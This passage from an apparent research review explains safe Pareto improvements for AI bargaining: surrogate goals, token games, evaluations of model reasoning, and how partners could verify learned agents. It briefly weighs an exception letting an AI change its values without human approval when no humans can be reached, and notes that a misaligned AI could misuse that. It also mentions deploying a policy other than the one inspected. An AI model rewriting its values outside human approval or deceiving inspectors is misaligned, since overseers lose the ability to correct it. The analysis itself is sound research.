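Agents can also lose the chance to use an improvement before they have considered it. According to the agenda, a surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason not to provoke them with inflated demands. That reason is weaker if the agent sets its demands first, knowing that a successor's surrogate goal will absorb the threats.

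Developers could rule out improvements by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and considers the added risk minimal. That may be optimistic, because an AI with bad goals could misuse permission to rewrite its values when nobody is available to object.

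The Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing whether current models make such mistakes. The planned evaluations check whether a model endorses irreversible commitments, overlooks a clearly advisable improvement, or misunderstands one after reading a definition. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first evaluations and a benchmark still under construction, and says that limited staff capacity is slowing the work. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and discusses what should count as an unambiguous failure.

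This is early work on how models reason about safe Pareto improvements, and it doesn't measure how much conflict those improvements prevent. The agenda says that, anecdotally, current models mostly reason poorly about them, even with substantial context. It also says that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

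Reading a partner's code is a demanding requirement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify by watching what the players do, so that courts or reputation could enforce them.

The main example is a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. Each country can assert its claim by announcement or with its navy. Instead of acting directly, both countries write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. Each pair of choices leads to a lottery over real actions that the countries agreed on in advance. The table shows their payoffs with and without this arrangement.

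| Choices | Acting directly | Writing the choice down |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the strategic situation is the same. (The 2025 workshop version has −5.5 in the last row, but the formula gives −4, which is the payoff from an even lottery between the first and last original outcomes.) If the countries play equivalent games in the same way, both do at least as well as before, without having to decide which of them should give way.

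This method, called a *token game*, cannot help in the asymmetric concert game. Both concerts are already efficient, so any improvement must leave their payoffs unchanged. For player 1, a rule of the form "multiply by m and add b" that keeps 4 at 4 and 2 at 2 must also keep 0 at 0. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the payoffs from a mismatch can't change. Promising not to attend one of the concerts doesn't help either, because it concedes the other concert.

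The paper's remaining method does work. Both players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to a different outcome if those choices clash. In the concert game, they could keep B and S and replace a mismatch with any better outcome, including the floor of (2, 1). Players can easily check the new outcome but not the default, since a player who knows that a mismatch leads to a lottery can claim that it would have insisted. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest cases where a default could be public, such as when a player is known to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper.

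### How transparent learned agents are

DiGiovanni and colleagues' procedure requires each program to recognise the other's structure and determine how it would respond to alternatives. A developer could write the renegotiation steps as ordinary code around a trained policy, and a partner could inspect that code. The trained policy might remain opaque, but in a small game both sides could run their policies together in a sandbox to see whether they clash.

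A sandbox would show that a utilitarian agent goes to B and an egalitarian one to S, but not whether a developer made its agent stubborn because the developer expected a floor. To check that, a partner would need to know how the developer would have trained the agent without the floor, which the finished weights don't record. A developer could also submit one policy for inspection and deploy another, unless someone both sides trust ran the agents.

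Surrogate goals might need less verification. DiGiovanni asks whether a principal could adopt one and then delegate fully to its AI, so that partners would only have to verify the change of goal. In the language model experiments, the three-step method has the advantage of readable control code, but each step still depends on a model's judgement. Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour more closely, but a partner could check it only through test results, and the fine-tuned models were tested on just 32 scenarios.

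Repeated play could reduce the need for inspection. Two agents that miss each other ten nights in a row have shown what their policies do, but they have also lost ten concerts. Their principals could agree beforehand that such a run triggers the lottery for (2, 1), and anyone could check whether the agents then followed it. An agent that faked a clash to trigger the lottery would gain nothing over conceding from the start, and would lose the ten concerts.
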